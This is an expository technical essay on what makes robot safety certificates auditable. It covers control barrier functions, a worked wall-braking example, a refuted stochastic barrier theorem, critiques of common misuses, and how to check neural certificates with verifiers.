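# Auditability of safety certificates: what makes a guarantee checkable by an outside reader

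## What a safety certificate says and what it takes to audit one

A safety certificate is offered as grounds for believing that a controlled system, such as a robot arm, a drone or a car, will stay out of unsafe states as long as stated assumptions hold. It may be a function, a proof, a statistical bound or a written argument. Control engineers have used mathematical certificates for decades, and some researchers now want them for AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers supply a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces "an auditable proof certificate".

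Most people whose safety depends on a certificate had no part in writing it. A certificate is auditable if an outside reader, using only the published material, can confirm its claim or find where it fails. How hard the audit is depends on what the certificate consists of. In robotics, the certificate is very often a function of the robot's state.

### States, safe sets and barrier functions

The state of a robot is the list of numbers that, together with its future commands, fixes how it will move. For a cart on a rail, position and velocity are enough. The dynamics are the equations that give the state's rate of change, usually in the form

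$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the input (a motor torque, a braking command), $f$ the drift of the state when the input is zero, and $g$ the effect of the input. Motors and brakes have limits, so $u$ must come from a set $U$ of allowed inputs. The equations, the input limits and any bounds on disturbances such as wind make up the system model.

Someone must then say which states are acceptable. The set of all states in which a cart is not touching the wall is usually too large, because it includes a cart one centimetre from the wall and moving towards it at ten metres per second, which no brake can stop in time. A more useful set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025), a paper on cars braking where one side of the road is slippery, uses the term "constraint set"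 for whatever set the user asks for. This need not be a safe set that the available braking force can make invariant.

A barrier function lets a reader check by calculation that a claimed safe set is forward invariant. It is a function $h$ of the state, non-negative on the set and negative outside it, whose rate of change establishes the invariance. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo proved that, under a mild regularity condition, a system without inputs stays in such a set exactly when $h$ does not decrease at the boundary. Researchers rediscovered the condition several times, and in the 2000s it reappeared as a tool for verifying nonlinear systems, under the name "barrier certificate".

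A control barrier function (CBF) extends this to systems that somebody steers. The function $h$ is a CBF if, at every state in its domain,

$$\sup_{u \in U}\, \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The expression after "sup" is the rate of change of $h$ under the input $u$. For ordinary actuator limits, the supremum over $U$ is the largest rate that any allowed input can achieve, so the inequality holds at a state if at least one allowed input satisfies it. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing and passes through the origin, so $h$ may fall quickly far inside the safe set, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as $h$ nears zero. Ames and colleagues' main theorem adds two conditions: the gradient of $h$ must not vanish on the boundary, and the controller must be Lipschitz continuous, which rules out sudden jumps in the command between neighbouring states.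 Under these conditions, any controller that always picks an input satisfying the inequality keeps the system in the safe set.

A function with the right signs is easy to write down, but it does not by itself prove safety. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) calls such a function a candidate, and calls it "valid" only if it also satisfies the inequality throughout the set.

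### A robot, a wall and a brake

Suppose a robot moves on a straight track with a wall at one end. Let $p$ be its distance from the wall and $v$ its velocity, which is negative when the robot is approaching the wall. The motor can produce any acceleration $u$ between $-u_{\max}$ and $u_{\max}$, with positive $u$ pushing away from the wall. The dynamics are $\dot p = v$ and $\dot v = u$.

The distance itself, $h = p$, is the obvious candidate, but its rate of change is $v$, which does not contain $u$, so no command can influence that rate at that instant. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), a tutorial on misuses of CBFs, illustrates the problem with a robot that arrives at the wall at the speed of light. At that moment $p \ge 0$ still holds, but the robot is about to go through the wall.

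The repair is to subtract the stopping distance. Braking at $u_{\max}$ from speed $|v|$ takes $|v|/u_{\max}$ seconds at an average speed of $|v|/2$, and so uses up $v^2/(2u_{\max})$ metres. What remains is

$$h = p - \frac{v^2}{2u_{\max}} \quad \text{for } v<0, \qquad h = p \quad \text{for } v \ge 0.$$

Chen and colleagues give the same function, with position measured in the other direction, as a widely known valid CBF. To check it, differentiate for $v<0$:

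$$\dot h = v - \frac{v\,u}{u_{\max}} = v\left(1 - \frac{u}{u_{\max}}\right).$$

Since $v$ is negative and the bracket is never negative, $\dot h$ is at most zero. The robot reaches zero by braking fully, $u = u_{\max}$, which holds $h$ constant; any weaker braking makes $h$ fall. On the safe set $-\alpha(h)$ is zero or less, so the inequality holds there. It also holds there when the robot is standing still or moving away, because then $\dot h = v \ge 0$.

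For example, suppose the robot is 2 m from the wall, approaches at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is $2^2/(2\times 1) = 2$ m, so $h = 0$. After one second of full braking, its speed is 1 m/s, its distance from the wall is 0.5 m, and $h$ is still zero. After two seconds, it stops exactly at the wall.

Suppose instead that the brake delivers 0.8 m/s². The robot now needs 2.5 m to stop but has only 2 m, so it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The algebra above is still correct, so a reader who checked only the derivation would have approved the certificate for a robot that crashes. Readers therefore need to be able to audit the braking figure as well as the proof.

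A floor that slopes towards the wall by just over one degree is enough to reduce the robot's braking by 0.2 m/s². *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) treats the same system with a braking limit of 1 and an unknown push of bounded size, and its braking argument works only if the push stays below 1. Delay also increases the stopping distance. A robot that takes 0.15 s to react at 2 m/s travels another 0.3 m before it starts braking. The safe distance in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) therefore depends on the controller's cycle time and the robot's maximum acceleration as well as its braking force.

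### Five things a reader must be able to examine

An audit of the wall robot has to cover the exact claim, the assumptions, the certificate, the procedure that checks it, and how well the checked model matches the robot. An error in any one of them can go unnoticed if only the other four are checked.

"The robot is safe" is too vague a claim to check. Kim asks authors to name the set, the domain on which they claim safety, and whether the claim holds in continuous time or only at the controller's sampling instants. The wall function's domain, for example, cannot extend beyond the safe set, because where $h$ is negative and the robot is still approaching, the inequality requires $h$ to rise, and full braking only keeps it level. Ames and colleagues' theorem guarantees that, on a larger domain, the controller also steers a system back into the safe set after a small excursion, but this guarantee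 does not apply to the wall robot. Gacsi and colleagues define a CBF with a strict inequality, which the wall function fails on its own boundary. A reader therefore needs to know which definition a paper uses to confirm or refute its claim that "h is a CBF".

Assumptions are easiest to audit when a paper lists them. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a planner that brings awkwardly shaped robots to rest inside a goal region, and it lists six numbered assumptions behind its guarantee. For example, tracking errors, delay and braking must stay within declared bounds, and the map must cover all occupied space for as long as the plan relies on it. A list with figures is even better, because a reader can measure against them. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial arm that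 slows down as people approach, and gives a reaction time of 0.15 s, a braking deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a human speed of 1.6 m/s and a minimum separation of 0.25 m.

Regulators write down some of these figures for public roads. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a set of slides on the engineering association's standard for automated driving, quotes a German rule under which a vehicle may assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule that classifies any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The finished standard sets out minimum assumptions about other road users, but its working group says on IEEE's *WG* page that the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". Publishing the assumptions makes them easier to dispute, but they may still be false on a given road.

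For the wall robot, the certificate is one line of algebra. For many recent systems, it is a neural network trained to behave like a barrier function, so the certificate is the list of trained weights. An outside reader cannot check it with only a description of the network's layers or a plot of the safe region.

The check for the wall robot took a few lines of calculus. For a network, a program must verify two conditions, which Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) give in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*: at every acceptable state, either the network's value is negative or the CBF inequality holds, and at every unacceptable state, the value is negative. Because there are infinitely many states, testing even a million of them cannot prove that the conditions hold. Earlier work gave the negation of these conditions to a solver,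 which searches for a state that violates them. Vertovec and colleagues replace the conditions with simpler, stricter ones. Any network that passes is valid, but a valid network may fail.

A verifier's rejection does not show that a candidate is unsafe. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the most successful outside planner found routes for 119 of 139 tasks, and the verifier certified 13 of those routes. The other 106 may include dangerous ones, but Zheng and colleagues treat rejected candidates as unresolved. Some checking programs also output a witness, which is extra evidence, such as a proof or a counterexample, that a smaller program can confirm.

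The remaining check is whether the model matches the machine, and the wall robot failed it. Reading alone can't reveal a weak brake, so somebody has to measure it or keep a log. If the weak-braked robot had recorded $h$, computed with the assumed 1 m/s², the log would have shown $h$ falling from 0 to −0.32 in the first second of full braking, when the certificate required it to stay at 0. The collision comes about 0.4 s later. The drop can't help that robot, which is already braking as hard as it can, but it shows anyone who reads the log afterwards that the assumption was false. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test that runs while the robot operates.

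### What code, benchmarks and failures can each expose

Open code lets a reader inspect the certificate and rerun the check. It can also reveal a gap between the paper's claim and what was built, or an assumption the paper never mentions, such as a braking limit that appears only in a settings file. *parallelcbf* (2026), a software framework for robot safety filters, supports auditing with built-in logging, rules for halting a run, dataset validation and advance registration of experiments, and automated tests exercise 91% of its safety code. This is good evidence that the program does what its programmers intended, but it provides no evidence that a physical robot behaves as the code assumes, for example that it can brake as hard as the settings file says.

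A reproducible benchmark lets a reader run the controller under conditions its authors did not choose. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points to safe-control-gym, a shared test environment with explicit constraints, dynamics and disturbances, and warns that comparisons mean little unless everyone uses the same criterion for satisfying a constraint. Benchmarks are good at exposing claims that are too broad and assumptions that are too generous. For example, Kim simulated a robot with inertia among obstacles, running 100 random trials per setting. With one tuning of the CBF controller, there were no collisions at a speed limit of 1 m/s, but 31% of trials ended in a collision when Kim raised the limit to 2 m/s without changing the tuning. A benchmark confined to the lower speed would have missed this failure. Kim rightly concludes that although collisions refute a tuning, their absence does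 not prove it valid. A simulated benchmark also compares one model with another, so on its own it cannot expose a mismatch with the hardware.

A published negative result can bear on any of the five. A violating state refutes the certificate, a bug report refutes the checking procedure, and a crash refutes the match with the machine. Negative results are especially valuable when they expose assumptions that nobody knew they were making. *Silicon Language* (2026) describes a robot, Di-Ting, that was following a person down a slope when its estimate of the ground plane tilted. The software clipped off the lower part of the person's body and decided that the rest was too small to be human, so the robot lost its guide and stopped. The threshold for removing the ground from the sensor data had implicitly assumed roughly level ground. The paper gives a rule for other robots, which is not to copy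 that threshold blindly on slopes steeper than about 8°. One incident is weak evidence for the exact figure, but later readers now know what to test. A paper that counted only collisions would have left this episode out, because the robot came to a safe halt.

### Worst-case, probabilistic and documentary guarantees

The wall certificate is a worst-case guarantee, meaning it covers every state in the set and every disturbance within the stated bounds. One counterexample that satisfies the assumptions is enough to refute it, which makes this the easiest kind of guarantee to refute and, when the proof is available, to confirm. But according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints of this kind need accurate models and an allowed input at every step, and they make a system cautious.

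A probabilistic guarantee gives an upper bound on the chance of failure. One way to get this bound is to use a barrier function $B$ for random systems, with the signs reversed, so that $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe states, and does not increase in expected value as the system runs. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of $B$ at the start, so a starting value of 0.01 means a risk of at most 1%. One crash does not refute such a claim, so an auditor needs many runs and must know that they came from the conditions assumed in the guarantee.

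Testing alone can also support a bound. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without intervention, from which one may infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But if failures occur independently at a constant rate, a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing its first million without one. They also warn that the inference no longer holds if other drivers start behaving differently around such cars. *Physical AI* raises another problem with averages, which is that a system can stay within a limit on expected harm and still do badly on an individual run.

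*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks safety in three levels: constraints the system is guaranteed to satisfy, constraints it satisfies with a given probability, and constraints it is only encouraged to satisfy. Training a robot with a penalty for near-collisions belongs to the third level. This may work well, but it gives an auditor no bound to check.

A documentary guarantee is a structured argument in words, backed by evidence, and its fullest version is the safety case. *Trusta* (2023) describes a tool that helps engineers build and check such arguments, and includes one for a warehouse trolley that travels at up to 1 m/s and brakes at up to 0.5 m/s². The claim that the trolley can start braking at the right time relies on a reaction time under 0.1 s. Another part of the argument splits "the goods on the shelf will not slide" into smaller claims about friction, down to a friction coefficient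 above 0.2. A program can confirm that the smaller claims imply the larger one. A coefficient of 0.2 also leaves a comfortable margin, since the goods need only about 0.05 to stay in place at that deceleration. But the support for 0.2 is that friction between goods and shelf is "usually" greater than that, so an auditor would ask about possible exceptions, such as shrink-wrapped boxes on a steel shelf.

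### Repeating a computation and reproducing a finding

Even if everything behind the wall certificate is released, a reader who runs the program and gets the same answer has only repeated a computation. To reproduce the finding independently, the reader would have to write a new program from the published description, or build another robot, and get the same result.

The usual terms are easy to misread. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society, awards badges to papers whose artifacts (code, data, logs and the like) have been checked. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines "reproducibility" as an independent group obtaining the result with the authors' own artifacts, and "replicability" as the group doing so with artifacts it made itself. ACM therefore uses "replication" for what is ordinarily called independent reproduction. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology*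 (2020) records that the society swapped the two definitions that year, so "reproduced" on a badge from before mid-May 2020 means what "replicated" means on a later one.

Rerunning the original code takes little effort and catches problems such as missing files, results that depend on a lucky random seed, and tables that do not match the program's output. It cannot catch an error built into the code, because the reader runs the same code. Independent work can catch such an error, but it takes far more effort, and any disagreement must then be investigated, since the mistake may lie in the new version. For example, anyone who reruns the wall robot's program with the line "maximum braking = 1" will find the robot safe every time, on any computer. Someone who builds the robot and times its stop from 2 m/s will measure two and a half seconds instead of two, and will learn that the robot brakes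 less strongly than the program assumes.

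## Errors found by reading published guarantees

A reader can audit a proof using only the paper, because the paper contains the whole argument. In 2021 a control engineering journal published a theorem about safety that a two-line counterexample refutes. The referees missed the error, other researchers built on the theorem, and its author later helped to refute it.

### A promise of safety with probability one

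The theorem covers systems that random disturbances push around, such as a drone in gusty wind. Engineers call these systems stochastic and write them as

$$dx = \big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\,dt + \sigma(x)\,dW.$$

The first term is the ordinary model over a short time step $dt$, and the second adds noise. $W$ is Brownian motion, a random path that moves over a time $t$ by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance $t$. The factor $\sigma$ sets how strongly the noise acts on the state.

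Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, looked for a barrier inequality that would keep such a system in its safe set for all time with probability one. With noise, the average rate of change of $h$ is

$$\tilde\mu = \nabla h\cdot\big(f+gu\big) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\sigma^{T}\,\nabla^2 h\,\sigma\big),$$

where the last term comes from the curvature of $h$. Clark's Theorem 3 states that if the controller always picks an input with $\tilde\mu \ge -h(x)$, a system that starts in the safe set stays there with probability one. Clark calls a function that allows this a zero-CBF, because it falls to zero at the boundary. The journal *Automatica* received the paper in January 2020, accepted it in March 2021 and put it online that May, as the published version, Clark (2021), *Control barrier functions for stochastic systems*, records.

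*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), a short letter whose second author is the same Clark, refutes the guarantee. In a system with no drift and no control, where $f=0$, $g=0$ and $\sigma=1$, choosing $h(x)=x$ makes the safe set $x\ge 0$. Then $\tilde\mu=0$, and the inequality becomes $0\ge -x$, which is true everywhere in the safe set. But $x$ is plain Brownian motion. If it starts at 0, it is as likely to be negative as positive at any later moment. If it starts at 1, it has a 32% chance of dropping below zero within one unit of time and a 92% chance within a hundred.

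The inequality limits only the average rate of change of $h$. Without noise, $h$ changes at exactly that rate, so a rate of zero at the boundary is enough to stop the system there. But noise can push individual paths across the boundary even when $h$ stays level on average.

Clark's theorem requires the inequality at all times, and Brownian motion violates it once $x$ is negative, so a strict reader might reject that counterexample. An earlier counterexample avoids this problem. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, noticed that Clark's theorem contradicts another published result, which gives a non-zero chance of leaving the safe set. They built a one-dimensional controller to find out which was right. Near the boundary, with the boundary placed at zero and the noise scaled to one, their system obeys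 $dx = -x\,dt + dW$. Since $\tilde\mu$ equals $-h$ on both sides of the boundary, the inequality always holds, but the path still crosses the boundary. Their paper appeared more than a year before the letter, which does not cite it. The paper's title doesn't mention an error in Clark's work, so someone searching for corrections could easily have missed it.

### The broken step

Clark's proof uses a small level $\theta$ above zero and the times when $h$ crosses it. The first rise above $\theta$ is at time $\zeta_0$, the next fall below it is at $\eta_1$, the next rise is at $\zeta_1$, and so on. Clark then constructs a second process, $U$, which starts at $\theta$ and stays constant while $h$ is above $\theta$. While $h$ is below $\theta$, $U$ receives the same noise as $h$ and drifts downwards at the rate $\theta$. In this region $h$ falls no faster than that on average, so $U$ ought to stay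 below $h$. Doob's inequality bounds the chance that $U$ drops far below zero, and the bound shrinks as $\theta$ does. If $U$ is always below $h$, the same bound applies to $h$.

Clark uses induction to show that $U$ is always below $h$, arguing that if the claim holds up to one crossing, it holds up to the next. This proves the claim for all time only if the intervals between crossings together cover all time, and for Brownian motion they do not. Once the path reaches $\theta$, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval starting at that moment, however short, so the next fall happens at the same instant as the rise. All the crossing times from $\zeta_0$ onwards therefore coincide, and the induction never gets past the first one.

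The proof by So and colleagues takes a few lines. In any short span after $\zeta_0$, the path is as likely to end below $\theta$ as above it, so the chance of an immediate fall is at least one half. Blumenthal's 0–1 law implies that this chance is either 0 or 1, so it must be 1.

The induction leaves out local time, which measures how much time a path spends near a level. Whenever $h$ touches $\theta$, the noise switching on and off adds a little to $U$ but not to $h$. These additions build up and can raise $U$ above $h$.

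### The repair and its price

Clark's paper has a second construction, the reciprocal CBF, a function $B$ that grows to infinity at the boundary. The proof that it guarantees safety, Theorem 2, used the same faulty induction. So and colleagues could neither complete that argument nor find a counterexample, so they wrote a different proof that accounts for local time. It yields a repaired condition for $h$ as well. Put $B=1/h$ and let $\tilde\sigma$ be the strength of the noise in $h$. The average rate of change of $B$ is then

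$$-\frac{\tilde\mu}{h^2}+\frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{h^3}.$$

The reciprocal construction requires this to be at most $\alpha_3(h)$, where $\alpha_3$ is a function of the same kind as the $\alpha$ in the ordinary CBF inequality. Multiplying by $-h^2$ gives

$$\tilde\mu-\frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{h}\;\ge\;-h^2\,\alpha_3(h).$$

Plain Brownian motion fails this test, as it should, because the left side is $-1/h$, which falls without bound near the boundary while the right side goes to zero.

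The new term $\tilde\sigma^2/h$ requires very strong control near the boundary, where $h$ is small. With noise of strength 1, the controller must push $h$ upwards at a rate of about 100 when $h=0.01$ and about 1,000 when $h=0.001$. This rate grows without limit as $h$ approaches 0, so a robot with limited actuators can't meet the condition unless the noise fades out at the boundary. Wind, for example, does not fade out near a wall.

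A force that grows without limit near the boundary can still fail to keep the system from reaching it if the force grows too slowly. For a force proportional to $h^{-p}$ under constant noise, So and colleagues show that the system reaches the boundary with positive probability when $p$ is below 1 and never reaches it when $p$ is above 1. They also state in their lemma that $h$ keeps a positive distance from zero for all time in the second case, but the derivation in their appendix correctly shows that $h$ comes arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. The error doesn't affect the safety claim, but it shows that papers that refute a guarantee need checking too.

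Clark's original inequality still gives a weaker guarantee. Up to the moment of exit, $e^{t}h$ does not fall on average. If $h$ is at most $M$, then the chance of staying safe until time $T$ is at least $e^{-T}h(x_0)/M$. For a system that starts where $h = M$, this lower bound is 37% after one unit of time and 5% after three. The true chance may be much higher, but the inequality alone does not prove that.

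### How far the error travelled

Three other theorems in Clark's paper depend on Theorem 3. Theorems 4 and 5 extend it to systems where the input acts on $h$ only indirectly, as it does for the robot braking before a wall, and Theorem 7 extends it to noisy sensors. The system $dx=-x\,dt+dW$ satisfies the conditions of Theorems 4 and 5, so it is a counterexample to them as well.

Clark also simulated ten agents that started on a circle of radius 150 and had to reach the opposite side while staying 10 units apart, with noise in both their motion and their sensors. The agents under the new controller avoided every collision, which was consistent with the theorem even though the theorem was false.

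So and colleagues name five later works that used the guarantee. The earliest, *Safe Optimal Control Using Stochastic Barrier Functions and Deep Forward-Backward SDEs* by Pereira, Exarchos and colleagues, appeared in September 2020, half a year before *Automatica* accepted Clark's paper. Pereira and colleagues describe a neural network controller whose final layer picks a command that satisfies the inequality. They claim safety with probability one in Theorem 1 and describe the proof as a generalization of Clark's Theorem 3. Nishimura and Hoshino's system is a counterexample to this version too. Pereira and colleagues simulated a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a car, and report that the systems never left the safe set during training. The simulations were finite and used discrete time steps, so they could not have tested a claim about continuous time.

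The other four papers extend the idea. *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2021), by Song and colleagues, covers teams of robots. *Non-smooth Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023), by Vahs and Tumova, covers safe sets with corners, and their *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (2023) covers robots with uncertain position estimates. The fourth is *Safe Collective Control under Noisy Inputs and Competing Constraints* (2023), by Enwerem and Baras. That paper and the one on corners now cite the refutation. The citation alerts readers to the problem, but anyone relying on either paper must still check which condition its current proof uses.

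*Automatica* published its own correction in October 2025, more than four years after the theorem went online. In Clark (2025), *Author's Reply to 'Comment(s) on "Control barrier functions for stochastic systems"'*, Clark agrees that Theorem 3 is incorrect and supplies a corrected proof of Theorem 2. The Washington University in St. Louis page for Clark's *Control barrier functions for stochastic systems* lists 94 citations and reproduces the original abstract, which claims safety with probability one for both constructions.

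### A certificate that cannot exist

A theorem can also be true but useless if nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, in a 2016 *Automatica* paper, Romdlony and Jayawardhana proposed a single function, called a control Lyapunov–barrier function, that would both steer a system to a goal and keep it away from a bounded set of unsafe states. *Comment on "Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function"* (Braun and Kellett, 2020) shows that the functions used in two of the 2016 paper's propositions cannot exist, so the paper's own examples violate its assumptions.

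For a robot on a flat floor, the function can be pictured as a landscape. It must rise in every direction far from the goal, form a hill over the obstacle, and slope everywhere else so that the robot can always move downhill to the goal. But a bowl with a hill inside it has a mountain pass behind the hill. The ground is level at the top of the pass, so no command takes the robot downhill from there. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) states more generally that no such function exists if the unsafe set has a bounded, separate piece, such as a pillar in a room. A reader can guard against guarantees that rest on conditions no function can meet by asking for one worked example that checks every condition.

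### Theorems that assume the safe controller

Kim describes a related fault in which the theorem is true and its conditions can hold, but nobody has shown that they do. The simplest example assumes that some controller keeps the robot in the safe set, then concludes that the robot stays in the safe set under that controller. Nobody would publish this as it stands, but Kim complains that many CBF papers verify no more than this. They define a function from the geometry, typically the squared distance to an obstacle minus a squared radius, call it a CBF, and cite the standard theorem. The function is only a candidate until it is proved valid, which is the hard part.

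At every state in the set, at least one allowed command must satisfy the inequality, a requirement called feasibility. The controller usually solves a small optimization problem many times a second to find the command closest to the desired one among those that satisfy the inequality. If no such command exists, the problem has no solution and the theorem doesn't cover what the robot does next. Authors can avoid this problem in the proof by letting the input be any real number, but then the certificate may require a force that the motor can't produce.

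Feasibility also depends on $\alpha$. A steep $\alpha$ lets the robot approach fast and brake late, which takes more force. A shallow one makes the robot slow down early, so the safety condition is easier to satisfy, but it may keep the robot from moving near harmless obstacles. An author can also shrink the domain, for example by capping the speed, if the paper then claims safety only within the smaller domain.

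Mestres and Cortés say that every candidate is a CBF when the safe set is bounded, but this does not settle Kim's objection, because Kim uses "candidate" differently. Mestres and Cortés use "safe set" to mean a set that some controller can already keep the system inside, and they place no limits on inputs. Kim requires only that a candidate's set avoid the obstacles, which leaves open whether any controller can keep the robot inside it.

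A valid control barrier function does not guarantee a usable controller. Mestres and Cortés construct a system on a disc where every state has a safe input, but the safe inputs form two separate groups. Only the first group is available on the left part of the disc's edge, and only the second on the right part. Any controller that keeps to safe inputs along the edge must jump from one group to the other, so it can't be continuous, and the standard theorem requires more than continuity. The system does not have the form $f(x)+g(x)u$ used in most robot models, so the example shows that the theorem's assumptions can fail but gives little evidence of how often real robots run into the problem.

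Kim also criticizes the choice of test system. Many papers state a theorem for general robots and then demonstrate it on a model without inertia, where the command sets the velocity directly. Such a robot stops the moment the command is zero, so among fixed obstacles it is safe if it does nothing, and almost any sensible rule will keep it from hitting them. Kim calls these systems passively safe. A robot arm is also passively safe when the model treats joint velocity as the command and leaves the motors to track it. Avoiding collisions on such a model is poor evidence for a theorem about robots with momentum.

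Kim argues convincingly in the tutorial that the pattern is a mistake, but cites no paper that makes it and gives no count of how many do.

### What the simulations add

Kim's simulations compared two controllers in a 10 m by 10 m space with ten round obstacles, using 100 trials per setting. One controller used a CBF, and the other used a naive rule that only required the robot to be clear of obstacles one or two time steps ahead.

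Without inertia, a point robot and a three-jointed arm had no collisions under either controller, at any setting. With inertia, the naive controller led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on the speed limit, because it checked only two time steps ahead. Each step lasted 0.01 s, so a robot moving at 1 m/s would cover 2 cm in that time, but it needs 10 cm to stop with the simulated brake of 5 m/s².

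The CBF controller's results for the robot with inertia depended on the speed limit and on the gain that sets how steep $\alpha$ is. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision.

| Gain | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 74 |

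The solver seldom failed to find a valid command, even in the worst settings. At gain 5 and 2 m/s, 80% of trials ended in a collision, but the solver failed in only 1% of them. An auditor who checked the logs only for solver errors would have missed nearly all the collisions.

Acceleration does not change distance instantly, so Kim applies the inequality twice, once to the distance and once to the result. For a robot facing a flat wall, the first application limits the approach speed to the gain times the distance $p$. To stay at that limit all the way to the wall, the robot must brake at the gain times its speed. At a gain of 2 and a speed of 5 m/s, the required braking is 10 m/s², twice what the simulated motor can deliver. The certificate is therefore invalid for a flat wall at that setting, although the corresponding cell in the table is zero.

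A setting can also pass this calculation and still be unsafe. At gain 5 and 1 m/s, the required braking is 5 m/s², just within the limit, but half of Kim's trials at that setting ended in a collision. Kim's robot faced ten discs instead of one wall, and its controller acted in steps instead of continuously. A reader cannot tell from the published rates which difference matters.

A second study put a robot without inertia among 10 to 20 moving obstacles that represented people. Standing still is no longer safe, because an obstacle can run into the robot. Kim trained two controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over many attempts. One had an ordinary reward, and the other was also penalized for violating the barrier inequality. Kim then tested each controller with and without a CBF filter that corrected its commands while it ran, using 500 new episodes for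 every combination and crowd size.

With 20 obstacles, the ordinary controller collided in 19.4% of episodes and the one with the barrier reward in 15.6%. That gap is about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent, so chance could account for it. The filter made a clearer difference, but the two controllers still collided in 10.8% and 9.8% of episodes with it on. Kim suggests that the constraints for several obstacles can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and that acting in time steps of 0.1 s adds error. The filter did not meet the conditions of the standard CBF theorem, so these collisions don't contradict the theorem.

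### Conditional theorems and the limits of reading

All mathematics is conditional. A theorem that begins "if $h$ is a CBF" lets one person prove the general step once and leaves everyone else to check the condition for their own robot. Kim accepts this and calls the standard theorem correct. Papers that state their conditions and claim no more than the theorem gives therefore have a good defence against Kim's criticism. That defence does not cover a paper that claims in its abstract that the robot is safe but proves only that it is safe if a suitable controller exists. It also does not cover Clark's Theorem 3, which fails even when its condition holds.

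Reading is a good way to find these errors because each has a small, exact counterexample or an identifiable missing step. It is much less reliable for confirming that a proof is right. Referees read and passed Clark's proof, and the letter that corrected it was published with a contradiction between its lemma and its appendix. A careful reading that finds no error is some evidence that a proof is right, but a counterexample is stronger evidence that it is wrong.

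A reader cannot find some errors by checking a published proof. The released program may use a different inequality from the one in the theorem, or rounding in the solver may let through commands that slightly violate the theorem's inequality. For a neural network, there may be no written argument to follow, only a statement that a program checked the guarantee.

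## Rerunning the verifier, and testing whether it can be trusted

To audit a certificate that is a neural network, an outside reader has to run a verifier. This requires the network's weights, a file specifying the property, and the same version of the verifier, with the same settings, as in the original run. The reader then has to decide how far to trust the verdict.

### One network, one query

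General-purpose verifiers require a single network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A safety certificate doesn't come in that form, because its claim also depends on the robot's controller and dynamics. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) show how to combine the certificate, controller and dynamics into the form a verifier requires.

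Their certificate is a network $V$ whose input is the robot's state. The claimed safe set is where $V$ is zero or less, so the sign is the opposite of that of $h$ in the earlier examples. Time moves in steps, and a fixed controller $\pi$ chooses each command, so a state $x$ leads to the next state $f(x,\pi(x))$. Let $c$ be a function that is positive at unacceptable states. Yang and colleagues train $V$ to approximate the highest value that $c$ will ever reach from the current state onwards. Training only approximates this, so they then check two conditions at every state:

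$$V(x)\le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; c(x)\le 0, \qquad V(x)\le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)\le 0.$$

The first keeps unacceptable states out of the claimed safe set. The second is forward invariance in discrete time.

To check the second condition, Yang and colleagues build a network with two outputs. The first, $y_1$, is the value of $V$ at the current state. The second, $y_2$, is the result of passing that state through the controller, then the dynamics, then another copy of $V$. The verifier searches a box, defined by limits on each coordinate, for a state where $y_1\le 0$ and $y_2>0$. If such a state exists, the verdict is SAT ("satisfiable") and the state is a counterexample. If none exists, the verdict is UNSAT and the condition holds throughout the box.

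For the robot that brakes before a wall, a reader can confirm the SAT verdict on the naive certificate $V=-p$ with a pocket calculator, without trusting the verifier. Here $p$ is the distance to the wall, each step lasts 0.1 s, and full braking is 1 m/s². At a distance of 0.1 m and an approach speed of 2 m/s, the certificate's value $y_1$ is −0.1, so the state counts as safe. After one step of full braking, the distance is $0.1-0.2+0.005=-0.095$ m, so $y_2$ is 0.095 and the robot is inside the wall.

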